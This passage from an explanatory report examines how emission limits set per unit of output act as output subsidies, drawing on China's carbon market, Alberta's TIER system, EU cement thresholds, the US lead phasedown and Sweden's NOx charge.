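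Fischer describes two exceptions. Suppose paper mills in one country are under a cap and compete with mills under a standard in another. If trade lowers the allowance price for the capped mills, they may win customers from the mills under the standard, which then produce less and receive fewer allowances, so combined emissions can fall. The same can happen with products that people use together, such as electricity and steel. If trade makes electricity from a capped sector more expensive, manufacturers may buy less of both.

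### Why a state might choose the rate

Trade in the product can undermine a cap even without trade in allowances. This could have happened in the United States under the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule for existing power stations, but the rule never took effect. The plan let each state choose between a limit on emissions per megawatt-hour and a cap on total emissions, and electricity flows freely across many state borders.

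Suppose the carbon price is $40 a tonne in two neighbouring states. One caps emissions, and the other has a standard of 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which gives every power station there a subsidy of $20 per megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour, a gas plant costs $30 to run and emits 0.4 tonnes, while a coal plant costs $20 to run and emits 1 tonne.

| Plant | Running cost plus carbon price, in the state with a cap | The same after the $20 subsidy, in the state with a standard |
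|---|---|---|
| Gas | $46 | $26 |
| Coal | $60 | $40 |

The coal plant under the standard is $6 cheaper than the gas plant under the cap, so grid operators would use the coal plant first, although it is $14 more expensive once the cost of carbon is included. *Strategic Policy Choice in State-Level Regulation* (Bushnell, Holland and colleagues, 2017) shows that the plant with the higher true cost runs first whenever the subsidy is larger than the true difference in cost. As production moves across the border, the state with the standard issues more allowances. The state with the cap still issues the same number, and its remaining plants can use the allowances that the idle gas plant no longer needs.

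Fischer, Mao and Shawhan (2018), in *Trade between mass- and rate-based regulatory regimes*, studied two regions identical except for the type of rule. They found that trading electricity increases total emissions and that also trading allowances increases them further. In their simulation of the eastern United States, loosely based on the Clean Power Plan, the climate damage from allowance trade outweighed its savings. But either kind of trade can reduce emissions if one region's limit is much stricter than the other's.

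A state could still gain by choosing the rate. Bushnell and colleagues first assume that the carbon price stays the same whatever a state chooses. In the example above, switching from a cap to a standard then lowers the costs of the state's power stations by $20 per megawatt-hour, and the price of electricity falls by at most $20. The power stations' owners earn at least as much as before and customers pay no more, whatever the neighbouring states do. The state government loses the revenue from selling allowances. Owners of plants outside the scheme, such as existing nuclear and hydroelectric stations, also lose, because they sell at the lower price without the subsidy.

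In reality, the carbon price would depend on what each state chose. For example, a state with a cap could lower its own allowance price by importing electricity from neighbours with standards. Bushnell and colleagues simulated the power grid of the western United States to study these effects. A single cap for the whole region cut emissions by 21 percent and made society about $2 billion better off than no rule. The gain was about $200 million smaller with a separate cap for each state, and smaller still with a separate standard for each state. But the coastal states could benefit their own consumers and producers by leaving a common cap, as could the inland states by leaving a common standard. The likely outcome was a mixture of rules, with higher emissions than under a coordinated policy.

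## What happened to total emissions in China and Canada?

China's national carbon market, the largest in the world, and most of Canada's provincial systems limit emissions per unit of output. Total recorded emissions under such a scheme can rise because the output subsidy leads firms to produce more, in which case the rule itself has increased pollution. They can also rise without the rule increasing pollution, because customers want more of the product or the government brings more firms into the scheme.

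### How a Chinese power station earns allowances

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power stations. A station's allowances for electricity equal the amount it generates multiplied by a benchmark and correction factors, with no upper limit, according to the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics' market review, *2024年四季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2025). Before 2023, the formula used the amount of electricity a station supplied to the grid. Generation is easier to measure, but a station no longer loses allowances when its own pumps and fans waste power.

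Suppose a coal-fired unit emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour and its benchmark is 0.80. At 80 yuan per allowance, roughly the price at the end of 2023, each further megawatt-hour costs the owner 4 yuan in allowances. It would cost 68 yuan if the owner had to buy all the allowances at auction for that price.

There are four benchmarks, three for coal-fired units and one for gas. A single benchmark would leave the owners of the dirtiest coal units with large bills and give gas stations large surpluses. Separate benchmarks avoid this, but they also result in a larger subsidy per megawatt-hour for dirtier classes of plant. The ministry also exempts owners of gas-fired units from buying allowances to cover a shortfall, and no company has to cover a shortfall beyond 20 percent, so extra emissions past that point cost it nothing.

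The Ministry of Ecology and Environment also adjusts the benchmarks to match what the industry emits. Its *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* explains that officials based the 2022 benchmarks on the previous year's actual emissions. They issued 5.096 billion allowances for 2021 and 5.104 billion for 2022. Verified emissions were 5.094 and 5.091 billion tonnes, so the surplus was 0.03 percent in 2021 and 0.25 percent in 2022. The ministry says it intended this balance. Trading moved money from dirtier plants to cleaner ones, but the number of allowances followed the industry's emissions instead of limiting them.

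In March 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium smelting, under even more cautious rules that DICP's *2025年上半年碳市场运行与政策盘点* (2025) describes. For 2024, every company received allowances equal to its emissions. For 2025 and 2026, each industry's total allowances are meant to equal its total emissions. Within each industry, companies with low emissions intensity get a surplus and the others a shortfall, both within fixed limits.

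The 3,378 companies in China's carbon market in 2025 included 232 steel, 962 cement and 97 aluminium companies, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026). Liu's *China's Carbon Market System* (2025) reports that adding these companies raised covered emissions from about 5 billion to 8 billion tonnes. This was by far the largest increase in the market's history, and all of it came from existing emissions that the market had not previously covered.

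### Did emissions rise from 4.5 to 5.2 billion tonnes?

Critics of the Chinese market often point to an increase in emissions before the market expanded. S&P Global (2025), citing the ministry's statistics, reported that covered emissions had risen from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024 because the market had no absolute cap. That would be a 16 percent rise in three years.

The ministry's verified figure for 2021, however, is 5.094 billion tonnes. The lower number matches the market size officials gave when the market opened, so it was probably an early estimate based on older data. The rise from the verified figure to 5.2 billion tonnes is only 2 percent.

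That figure is probably too low, because from 2023 the ministry no longer counted the emissions from electricity that power companies buy from others. National statistics allow a rough check. China used about 8.3 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and 9.85 trillion in 2024, an increase of 18 to 19 percent. Emissions per kilowatt-hour were 10.8 percent lower in 2024 than in 2018, according to the ministry figures in Tian (2025), *2024年全国碳市场交易额创开市新高*. If all of that improvement came after 2021, emissions from electricity rose by about 6 percent. The ministry had earlier reported an improvement of 8.78 percent up to 2023, which implies a fall of about 2 percent in 2024 alone. If that was the only improvement after 2021, emissions rose by about 16 percent. The true increase is probably between the two.

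In either case, electricity use grew faster than emissions. Growth in output therefore accounts for the whole increase in emissions, which would have been larger without cleaner generation. The allowances are unlikely to have made output grow more than it would have with no rule, because the typical station needed about as many allowances as it received and its owner still had to pay for any improvements to the plant. In the simulation described below, the scheme raised the price of electricity by 0.26 percent between 2020 and 2023 and reduced output by 0.44 percent.

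China's total emissions rose, but probably not because of the rule. An absolute cap set at the 2021 level would have prevented the increase, but it would have made electricity more expensive or required faster investment in clean power. S&P Global's point about the missing cap is correct in that sense.

Global Times' *China's cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that China reduced emissions from coal- and gas-fired power by about 530 million tonnes between 2021 and 2025. Total emissions were growing for at least part of that time, so the ministry must be comparing the plants' emissions with what they would otherwise have emitted, and a reduction measured that way is compatible with a rising total.

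### A simulation of the market to 2035

*China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates the scheme's effects on the whole Chinese economy. It uses a general equilibrium model, a simulated economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The model has 31 industries, nine of which eventually join the carbon market, and uses plant-level data to represent cleaner and dirtier technologies within an industry. It also includes China's taxes, state-owned companies and the fixed prices at which power stations had to sell some of their electricity.

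The model runs year by year from 2020 to 2035, once with the carbon market and once without. In the main scenario, electricity benchmarks tighten by 0.5 percent a year at first and 1.5 percent a year from 2025. Benchmarks for the other industries tighten by 2.5 percent a year.

Over the whole period, the scheme cuts emissions by 18 billion tonnes, or 8.6 percent of what they would otherwise have been. Most of this comes late, after more industries have joined and the benchmarks have tightened:

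| Period | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes) | Cost per tonne avoided (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.6 | 43 |
| 2024–2026 | 1.4 | 46 |
| 2027–2035 | 16.3 | 92 |

Leakage to industries outside the market is small. Power stations burn less coal, which makes coal cheaper, and emissions from the uncovered industries rise by 0.2 percent.

The total cost is about 1.6 trillion yuan, or 0.1 percent of national income over the period. Goulder and colleagues value the avoided climate damage at about 9 trillion yuan, six times the cost. That estimate uses the Biden administration's figure of $51 of damage per tonne emitted in 2020. With lower or higher figures and different assumptions about the economy, the ratio of benefit to cost ranges from 4 to 27. Burning less coal would also make the air cleaner and prevent roughly two million early deaths, and including this benefit raises the ratio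 to 28.

Most of the climate benefit goes to other countries. If China receives only 6 percent of it, that share is worth between 0.2 and 1.6 times the cost of the scheme. The scheme is therefore clearly worthwhile for China itself only when the benefit of cleaner air is included.

### What the subsidy costs

Goulder and colleagues compared the scheme with an absolute cap that allows the same emissions each year. Under the cap, companies also receive free allowances, but they don't get extra ones for producing more. Output in the covered industries falls by 3.0 percent relative to the rest of the economy under the cap, but by only 1.3 percent under the actual scheme, because the scheme implicitly subsidizes output.

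Between 2020 and 2023, avoiding a tonne of emissions costs only 0.3 percent more under the scheme than under the cap, despite the subsidy. The difference is small because China already taxes the covered industries more heavily than the others, so companies make less steel and electricity than they would under an even tax system. Any carbon price reduces output further, and the subsidy makes that loss smaller. When the researchers reduced all existing tax rates by a fifth, the extra cost in those years rose to 10.5 percent.

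The advantage from taxes doesn't last. As the ministry tightens the benchmarks, the allowance price rises proportionally faster than the benchmarks fall, so the subsidy, which is the product of the two, grows. By 2030 the scheme is significantly more expensive than the cap, and over the whole period it costs 87 yuan per tonne avoided, compared with 82 yuan under the cap. A limit per unit is therefore fairly cheap at first, but becomes a worse option as a government seeks deeper cuts.

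The subsidy also slows the shift to other energy sources. Free allowances keep electricity from coal cheaper, so wind and solar output rises by only 4 percent under the actual scheme, compared with 14 percent under the cap.

Auctioning some allowances would lower costs even if emissions stayed the same. In the simulation, the government starts in 2025 by auctioning a tenth of the allowances for power stations and none for other industries. By 2035 it auctions all of the allowances for power stations and 30 percent of the rest. Costs fall by 29 to 43 percent. Part of the saving comes from the smaller output subsidy, and part depends on how the government uses the revenue. The saving is largest when the government uses it to cut taxes on wages and capital.

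Replacing the four electricity benchmarks with one would save about a third of the cost, again at the same level of emissions. More generation would move to stations that emit less. But this saving comes with large differences between regions:

| Region | Change in income with four benchmarks (billion yuan, 2020–2035) | With one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| East | −621 | +609 |
| Central | −707 | −1,327 |
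| West | −265 | −355 |
| China | −1,593 | −1,073 |

Losses in central China, which has many of the dirtiest coal plants, would almost double, while the richer east would gain. The four benchmarks serve as regional compensation, although they look wasteful as climate policy.

These results depend on how quickly the benchmarks tighten, and the government's latest target is less ambitious than the simulated one. The environmental plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for cutting emissions per unit of product in the market by about 3 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026). The simulated benchmarks fall by about 7 percent over five years for electricity and about 12 percent for other industries. If 3 percent is the target for the whole five years, total emissions will rise whenever output grows by more than about 0.6 percent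 a year. Goulder and colleagues argue that even their simulated benchmarks are too lenient. They estimate that benchmarks 8 to 10 percent lower would maximize net benefits and roughly double the emissions cut.

### China's move to absolute caps

On 25 August 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that the country's carbon market would move from intensity limits to absolute caps. ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope* reports that the market should cover all major industrial emitters by 2027, and that caps can begin that year for industries whose emissions are relatively stable. By 2030 the whole market should have an absolute cap, with the government giving away some allowances and auctioning others. A reserve of allowances will help steady the price.

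Some of the companies affected wanted this. A steel producer in Shandong told S&P Global that, with demand shrinking, "cutting total production and emissions is easier than cutting carbon intensity". Under an intensity limit, a steelmaker that closes a furnace loses the furnace's allowances, whereas under a fixed allocation it could sell them. Aluminium producers made the same argument. Some had moved smelters to provinces with plenty of hydroelectric power, but this earned them nothing in the carbon market, which covers only the smelters' direct emissions.

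Such companies would probably find a cap easy to meet, because emissions would fall anyway in a shrinking industry. A generous cap would pay them for closures they had already planned. A cap would matter more for electricity, where demand is growing, but it would also be harder to introduce there. A study by Tsinghua University and the power company China Three Gorges, which S&P Global also describes, warned that generators cannot fully pass their carbon costs on to customers. It recommended caution in setting the cap, because heavy industry is so important to the Chinese economy that emissions may not fall quickly after their peak.

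As of late 2026, the change has not yet happened. Gao (2026) reports in *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* that the ministry's allocation plan for 2026, published in September, keeps free allowances based on intensity for all four industries. The method for steel, cement and aluminium is the same as in 2025. The plan also sets the power industry's benchmarks for 2025, eight months after that year ended. Power companies therefore chose their 2025 output without knowing exactly how many allowances they would receive for each megawatt-hour.

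The ministry repeated the goals for 2027 and 2030 in its 2026 market report, according to Zhou (2026) in *2025年碳配额成交量创新高，全国碳市场扩容提速*. By then the market covered 3,680 companies and 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions, more than 65 percent of the national total, and officials were preparing to add petrochemicals, chemicals, paper and aviation. A cap can apply from 2027 at the earliest, and how much it restrains emissions will depend on how far below the industries' expected emissions the ministry sets it.

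### Canada's facility limits

Canada's federal government sets minimum standards for industrial carbon pricing. A province can run its own system if it meets them, and the federal system applies where a province has none. Quebec has an absolute cap, but the federal system and most other provincial systems set each facility's limit by multiplying its production by an emissions standard per unit. A facility earns a credit for each tonne it emits below its limit, and has to hand in credits or pay a fixed price for each tonne above it. The emissions standard works like a Chinese benchmark, and the government tightens it, in many cases by 2 percent a year. At that pace, a facility's limit still rises if its production grows by more than about 2 percent a year.

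### Alberta's surplus of credits

Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, has a system called the Technology Innovation and Emissions Reduction Regulation, or TIER. Its results for 2025 look like a success at first sight. Regulated emissions fell by almost 8 percent in one year, companies had smaller shortfalls to cover, and they requested more credits for beating their limits:

| Million tonnes | 2024 | 2025 |
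|---|---|---|
| Regulated emissions | 164.7 | 152.1 |
| Shortfalls that facilities had to cover | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Credits requested for beating the limit | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the government's data, shows that most of the fall in TIER's emissions total occurred because small oil and gas sites left the program. These sites don't have to take part, but many had joined because members were exempt from a federal charge on fuel. When the federal government removed that charge on 1 April 2025, the sites that would have owed money under TIER had no reason to stay, and many left. They still emit, but the TIER total no longer includes them.

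Other operators left only some of their sites in the system. TIER lets a company combine several small sites and report them as one facility. Suppose a company has ten sites, each with a limit of 10,000 tonnes. Five emit 8,000 tonnes each and five emit 12,000, so together they exactly meet their combined limit of 100,000 tonnes. If the company withdraws the five dirtier sites, regulated emissions fall from 100,000 to 40,000 tonnes and the remaining sites earn 10,000 credits, even though no site has reduced its emissions.

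Another company can then buy those credits and emit 10,000 tonnes above its own limit instead of cleaning up. In this case the rule would raise total emissions through the choice of which sites to count, not through the output subsidy. Foundation Economics calls this behaviour "cream-skimming" and identifies it as the main reason for the increase in credits in 2025. It is unclear how much cream-skimming raised actual emissions, because Alberta already had more credits than companies needed. Counting all emissions in the province, inside and outside TIER, would at least have shown that the sites were still polluting.

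Some of the fall was real. Power stations that had converted from coal to gas ran less, and newer gas plants, wind and solar replaced part of their output. The oil company Suncor replaced a boiler that burned petroleum coke, a very dirty fuel, with gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. It burned more gas but much less coke, and it earned separate allowances under the standard for power by selling electricity to the grid.

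In the oil sands, total emissions rose in 2025 at sites where companies pump steam underground to extract heavy oil. But the sites' combined shortfall under TIER stayed about the same, despite stricter standards, because emissions per barrel fell. Growth came mainly at sites with lower emissions per barrel, which owe little or earn credits. The data don't show whether companies expanded because of the credits, and oil prices or new pipelines may have mattered more.

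In 2025, Alberta's regulated companies together exceeded their limits by 8.7 million tonnes (shortfalls minus new credits). That was only about 6 percent of regulated emissions, compared with 7 percent in 2024. Emissions per unit of output have fallen faster than the standards have tightened, and unused credits have accumulated. By September 2026 companies held about 60 million credits, including those awaiting approval.

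Facilities used 12.7 million credits to cover their 2025 shortfalls, the most the rules allowed. At that rate, the existing stock would last almost five years even if nobody earned another credit. Because of this surplus, credits sell for less than the $95 a tonne that facilities could pay the government instead for 2025. The low price weakens both the incentive to reduce emissions per barrel and the subsidy for producing more barrels. In Alberta, the limit now barely constrains facilities, which is a bigger problem than the subsidy for production.

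### The 2026 agreement on Alberta's carbon price

In May 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, signed an agreement intended to raise the effective carbon price to $130 a tonne by 2040, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026). The effective price is what a company gains by avoiding a tonne of emissions, and in Alberta it depends on the market for credits. Raising the official payment does little while companies can buy cheap credits.

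The agreement was also meant to restore confidence in that market, but it had not done so by August, when credit prices fell again. Foundation Economics attributes this to continuing uncertainty and the time it will take to use up the surplus. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research organization, concluded in a study that the wider energy deal between the two governments would do little to reduce Canada's emissions, according to The Canadian Press.

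The governments have also planned to guarantee credit prices for projects that capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. In an analysis described in *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers* (Brezden, 2026), the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis warns that the public could bear more of the projects' risk. For example, if the government guaranteed $130 and credits sold for $40, taxpayers would owe the project $90 for every credit. The guarantee would make capture more attractive but would not reduce the surplus that keeps the credit price low.

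Tighter standards would deal with the surplus more directly. Ottawa had scheduled a 2026 review of its minimum standards for provincial systems, which require provinces to keep the carbon price effective. That is difficult when credits are so plentiful. If Alberta tightened its limits enough to use up the surplus, companies would have a stronger reason to cut emissions per barrel. But the allowances they received for each barrel would also be worth more, and Alberta's total emissions would still have no fixed limit.

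## Have firms produced more in order to earn allowances?

In the clearest case of firms producing more to earn free allowances, some European cement companies made extra clinker in 2012. But the reward came from a threshold in the European Union's rules and was much larger than an ordinary output subsidy. The effect of ordinary subsidies is harder to measure because output under them also changed for other reasons.

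### European cement plants and the 50 percent threshold

From 2013, the EU gave each cement plant a fixed number of free allowances based on its past output. But a plant that produced less than half of that output lost half of its allowances for the following year. Below a quarter it lost three quarters of them, and below a tenth it lost them all. Output in 2012 determined the allowances for 2013. Regulators wanted to stop companies from collecting allowances for idle plants. Many plants were close to these thresholds, because cement demand in several countries had fallen by half or more since 2007.

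*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker a year and would have made 400,000 tonnes in 2012. By making another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the threshold and keeps about 361,000 allowances that it would otherwise lose. The extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €8 per allowance, the allowances it keeps are worth €2.9 million and the extra emissions cost €0.64 million. The company therefore gains overall unless it loses more than about €2.25 million on making and selling the extra clinker.

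Under output-based allocation with the same benchmark, the plant would have earned only about 72,000 allowances for the extra 100,000 tonnes, too few to cover the emissions from producing them. The step gave it five times as many allowances for the same increase in output.

### How much extra clinker did they make?

Cement companies don't publish the output of each plant, but the EU publishes each plant's emissions, which closely follow its clinker production. Branger and colleagues used these figures to estimate the output of 246 plants. They used each plant's 2013 allowances to tell whether its 2012 output was above or below a threshold.

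They also had to estimate how much each plant would have produced without the thresholds. Using data from 2008 to 2011, they estimated how a plant's output usually changed with its country's cement consumption and national income, taking into account the plant's size, carbon intensity and distance from the coast. When national consumption fell by 10 percent, a plant's output typically fell by about 8 percent. They then used these relationships to adjust each plant's 2011 output for the economic changes of 2012. The relationships explain only about a fifth of the variation between plants and years, so the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random errors to find a plausible range.

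| Million tonnes of clinker in 2012 | Estimate without thresholds | Actual output | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where demand had collapsed | 47.2 | 54.4 | +7.2 | 5.0 to 9.2 |
| – of which Spain | 12.4 | 16.0 | +3.5 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| – of which Greece | 3.6 | 5.6 | +2.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Other countries | 80.2 | 79.4 | −0.8 | −4.2 to 2.5 |
| All | 127.4 | 133.8 | +6.4 | 2.3 to 10.2 |

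The excess of 6.4 million tonnes was about 5 percent of EU output and added 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This estimate depends on a modelled comparison, but other evidence supports it. In countries where demand had held up better, most plants were safely above the thresholds, and the model found no clear excess. In the countries where demand had collapsed, an unusual number of plants finished the year just above a threshold. The model predicted that 50 of the 117 plants in those countries would lose allowances, but only 20 did. Cement executives also confirmed in interviews that they had adjusted output to keep their allowances.

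Companies could sometimes reach a threshold without making more clinker overall. In one case, the threshold was in practice about 45 percent of a plant's historical emissions. A Spanish company's three plants emitted 42, 57 and 68 percent of their historical levels in 2011, and 50, 46 and 56 percent in 2012. By moving production to the first plant, the company raised it above the threshold and kept the other two above it.

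Companies that did make more avoided selling the extra output at home, where it would have lowered the price. Net clinker exports from the countries where demand had collapsed rose from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes in a year, mainly to Latin America and Africa. Most of that rise would probably have happened anyway because demand at home was so low. Branger and colleagues attribute 1.6 million tonnes of the excess to extra clinker exports and 1.7 million to clinker in exported cement. They assume that the remaining 3.9 million tonnes replaced cheaper cement ingredients such as slag and fly ash, although companies may have stored some of it. Using more clinker in cement also raises emissions per tonne of cement, so the rule increased both the industry's emission rate and its total emissions. The EU's absolute cap still limited emissions from all industries together.

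### Would a smooth rule have been better?

The thresholds cut the cement plants' allowances for 2013 by only 4 percent, to 138.1 million from the 144.5 million they would otherwise have received. The cut would have been 15 percent if companies had not adjusted their output. Branger and colleagues calculate that output-based allocation would have cut the number by 32 percent, and they suggest replacing the thresholds with it in industries like cement.

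That calculation assumes that output-based allocation would not itself have increased output. The researchers assumed this because cement companies said in interviews that they had not added the cost of carbon to their prices, even when their allowances were fixed. A subsidy would then have had no price rise to cancel. But the researchers acknowledge that standard economic theory predicts higher output under output-based allocation, and that they could not calculate how much higher. Their study is therefore strong evidence that firms respond to a large reward for producing more, but it does not measure the effect of a smooth subsidy.

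Firms in a growing industry may have other ways to earn allowances. People in the cement industry told the researchers that the rules for new plants could matter more when demand is rising. A company would have a reason to run a new plant unusually hard during the period that determines the plant's future allocation.

### Petrol blenders in the United States

In the American lead scheme, the reward for output attracted new firms. The Environmental Protection Agency at first averaged lead over all of a refinery's petrol, both leaded and unleaded. A refinery could therefore comply by making more unleaded petrol, even if it put more lead into the rest. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) explains that the agency wanted refineries to make more unleaded petrol because new cars needed it. By 1982 unleaded petrol was well established, and the agency began to count only leaded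 gallons. A gallon of alcohol mixed into leaded petrol also counted as a leaded gallon.

Suppose a service station buys 100,000 gallons of petrol with 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, the limit at the time, and adds 10,000 gallons of alcohol. The mixture still contains 110,000 grams of lead, but the limit for 110,000 gallons is 121,000 grams. The station can sell the 11,000-gram difference as credits, and a refinery that buys them can put that much more lead into its own petrol.

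Credits usually cost less than one cent per gram at first, and two to five cents after the agency let firms save them for later years. At those prices, each gallon of alcohol earned credits worth up to about one cent before 1985 and between two and six cents in the first half of that year. As the agency then tightened the limit, each gallon earned fewer credits, so the reward shrank.

The agency's rules treated anyone who blended fuel in this way as a refinery. Newell and Rogers report that 300 blenders were filing reports on credit trades by the beginning of 1985, and that the number doubled within a year. There were only about 250 traditional refineries. The total number of companies reporting to the agency rose from about 400 to about 900 in six months, according to GAO's *EPA Program to Assist Leaded-Gasoline Producers Needs Prompt Improvement* (1986). (GAO, then called the General Accounting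 Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

The blenders' alcohol was useful because it raises petrol's octane rating and so prevents engine knock, which is why refineries added lead. Newell and Rogers think blending was probably a cheap way to reduce the lead in each gallon. Its effect on total lead depends on how much fuel drivers bought. If alcohol only replaced petrol, so that drivers bought the same number of leaded gallons, the scheme allowed the same total lead as before. If cheaper fuel led them to buy more, the scheme allowed up to another 1.10 grams of lead for each extra gallon. The number of blenders shows that credits attracted firms, but not how much extra fuel those firms sold.

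The agency also worried that refineries would earn credits by making "leaded" petrol with only a trace of lead. It believed some older engines needed at least 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, so it stopped giving extra credits for going below that level.

Firms could also earn credits by overstating their output. The agency could check a refinery's lead use against lead manufacturers' sales records, but it had no equally good check on petrol volumes. More of its enforcement cases involved false output figures than false lead figures. At one refinery, employees overstated production for four quarters in 1983 and 1984, and the refinery used about 300 million grams more lead than the limit allowed. At 1.10 grams per gallon, covering that excess would take roughly 270 million gallons of petrol that was never made. The company discovered the fraud itself and reported it.

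But large exaggerations were probably uncommon. GAO compared the output that 160 refineries reported to the agency with the output they reported to the Department of Energy. For 91 percent of them, the agency's figure was lower than the department's or at most 10 percent higher. Blending explained some of the larger differences.

Total lead use still fell steeply. The agency cut the limit by 91 percent between 1982 and 1986, and sales of leaded petrol were already shrinking as drivers replaced their old cars. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that regulation of refineries caused 36 percent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988. A limit per unit controls the total much more easily when sales of the product are already falling.

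### Sweden's refunded charge

Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge has rewarded energy production since 1992. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009), in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, report that emissions per unit of energy at the covered plants fell from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour by 2007. But the plants' energy production rose by 77 percent, and their total emissions stayed fairly constant at about 15,000 tonnes a year.

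Part of that growth in energy came from adding plants to the scheme. At first, the charge applied only to units producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. The government lowered the threshold to 40 in 1996 and 25 in 1997, which increased the number of covered plants from about 200 to about 400. The added plants were already producing energy and emitting nitrogen oxides before they joined.

Figures from 2000 onwards are easier to compare, because the threshold has not changed since. They come from the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), its annual report on the charge:

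| Year | Energy produced (GWh) | Emissions per GWh (kg) | Total emissions (tonnes) | Refund per MWh (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 51,399 | 248 | 12,765 | 9.64 |
| 2010 | 85,476 | 191 | 16,337 | 9.59 |
| 2011 | 73,225 | 182 | 13,326 | 8.85 |
| 2024 | 65,217 | 176 | 11,453 | 8.61 |

Between 2000 and 2010, emissions per gigawatt-hour fell by 23 percent, but energy production rose by 66 percent and total emissions by 28 percent. The refund is unlikely to have caused this growth, because it was almost the same in both years. In 2011 production fell by 14 percent, although the refund fell by less than one krona per megawatt-hour. Many of these plants sell heat, so the weather probably affects production more from year to year than the refund does. A steady refund could still keep production somewhat higher every year, but that effect can't be seen in these figures.

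Since 2010, total emissions have fallen by 30 percent, mostly because the plants have produced less energy. Emissions per gigawatt-hour have fallen by only 8 percent, and the agency describes progress on them as stagnant.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner cite an estimate of what the refund costs society by encouraging too much production. The estimate, based on a survey of 114 plants between 1992 and 1996, is about one krona per kilogram of nitrogen oxides avoided. That is about 3 percent of the charge's total cost, compared with about 20 percent for monitoring equipment. This suggests that the incentive to overproduce was a minor problem in Sweden, but the estimate is a calculated cost and does not measure how much extra energy plants produced.

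The size threshold may even discourage production. The owner of a boiler that emitted 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour would have paid 15 kronor per megawatt-hour in 2024 and received 8.61 back. At just over 25 gigawatt-hours a year, that is a loss of about 160,000 kronor. Monitoring cost a plant another 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year in the 1990s. An owner could avoid both costs by keeping production just below the threshold. It is unclear whether owners do this, because the agency's statistics cover only units above the threshold.

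### Power stations in Alberta and China

How a regulator calculates the subsidy can affect which plants produce more. In *Carbon pricing with an output subsidy under imperfect competition*, Brown, Eckert and Eckert (2018) examine a two-phase policy for Alberta's power stations. The subsidy depended on each station's own emissions intensity in the first phase, but in the second it was the same for every station per megawatt-hour, based on an efficient level of emissions.

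Suppose the carbon price is $30 a tonne, a coal plant emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant emits 0.4. If each plant receives allowances for 80 percent of its own emissions, the coal plant pays $6 per megawatt-hour and the gas plant pays $2.40. If both instead receive 0.4 allowances per megawatt-hour, the coal plant pays $18 and the gas plant pays nothing. The cost difference between them rises from $3.60 to $18, the same as under a carbon tax without refunds. The second method still subsidizes electricity, but it no longer gives the dirtier plant a larger subsidy.

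According to Olmstead and Yatchew's *An Alberta Advantage*, owners of the province's subsidized coal plants expected coal power to become less profitable and retired many units much earlier than the law required. They converted many of these units to gas, which roughly halved emissions per unit of electricity. The subsidy may have kept gas-fired output higher than a tax would have, but it did not stop the shift away from coal.

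China's regional pilot schemes, which preceded the national market, allow another comparison because some limited total emissions and others limited intensity. In *Imperfect (Re)allocation in Imperfect Markets*, Van Biesebroeck and Zheng (2024) study them using difference-in-differences, which compares changes in regulated firms with changes in similar unregulated firms over the same period to remove growth common to both. They find that both kinds of scheme can reduce carbon emissions, but lower emissions alone don't rule out an effect from the output subsidy.

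The effect of an ordinary subsidy on output is probably small compared with changes in demand. Goulder and colleagues simulated China's national market and found that the subsidy preserved less than 2 percent of the covered industries' output, which is small compared with the growth in China's electricity use. Even the cement thresholds raised EU clinker output by only 5 percent, in a year when cement consumption fell by 13 percent. But the effect can be much larger where many plants are close to a threshold. In Greece, the thresholds raised clinker output by an estimated 56 percent.

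## Why do governments accept the subsidy?

Governments often subsidize output on purpose. Some fear that a full carbon price would drive factories abroad, and some want a limit that adjusts when the economy grows faster than expected. Others need industry to agree to the rule.

### Keeping production at home

A carbon price in one country makes steel and cement more expensive to produce there. If buyers switch to imports from a country without a carbon price, some of the emissions move abroad instead of disappearing. This is called leakage, and an output subsidy reduces it by keeping the domestic product cheap.

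Suppose buyers in the one-product example can import an identical product for $70, and that producing each imported unit emits 1 tonne. With no rule, the domestic product costs $50 and nobody imports. A $40 tax raises the domestic price to $82, so buyers import everything. Under the standard of 0.6, the domestic price is only $58, so domestic firms keep their customers. The government could instead keep the tax and charge importers the same $40 a tonne, which would raise the import price to $110.

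| Policy | Supplier | Price | Units | World emissions if imports emit 1 tonne per unit | World emissions if imports emit 0.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Domestic | $50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Tax | Foreign | $70 | 130 | 130 | 65 |
| Standard of 0.6 | Domestic | $58 | 142 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Tax and border charge | Domestic | $82 | 118 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

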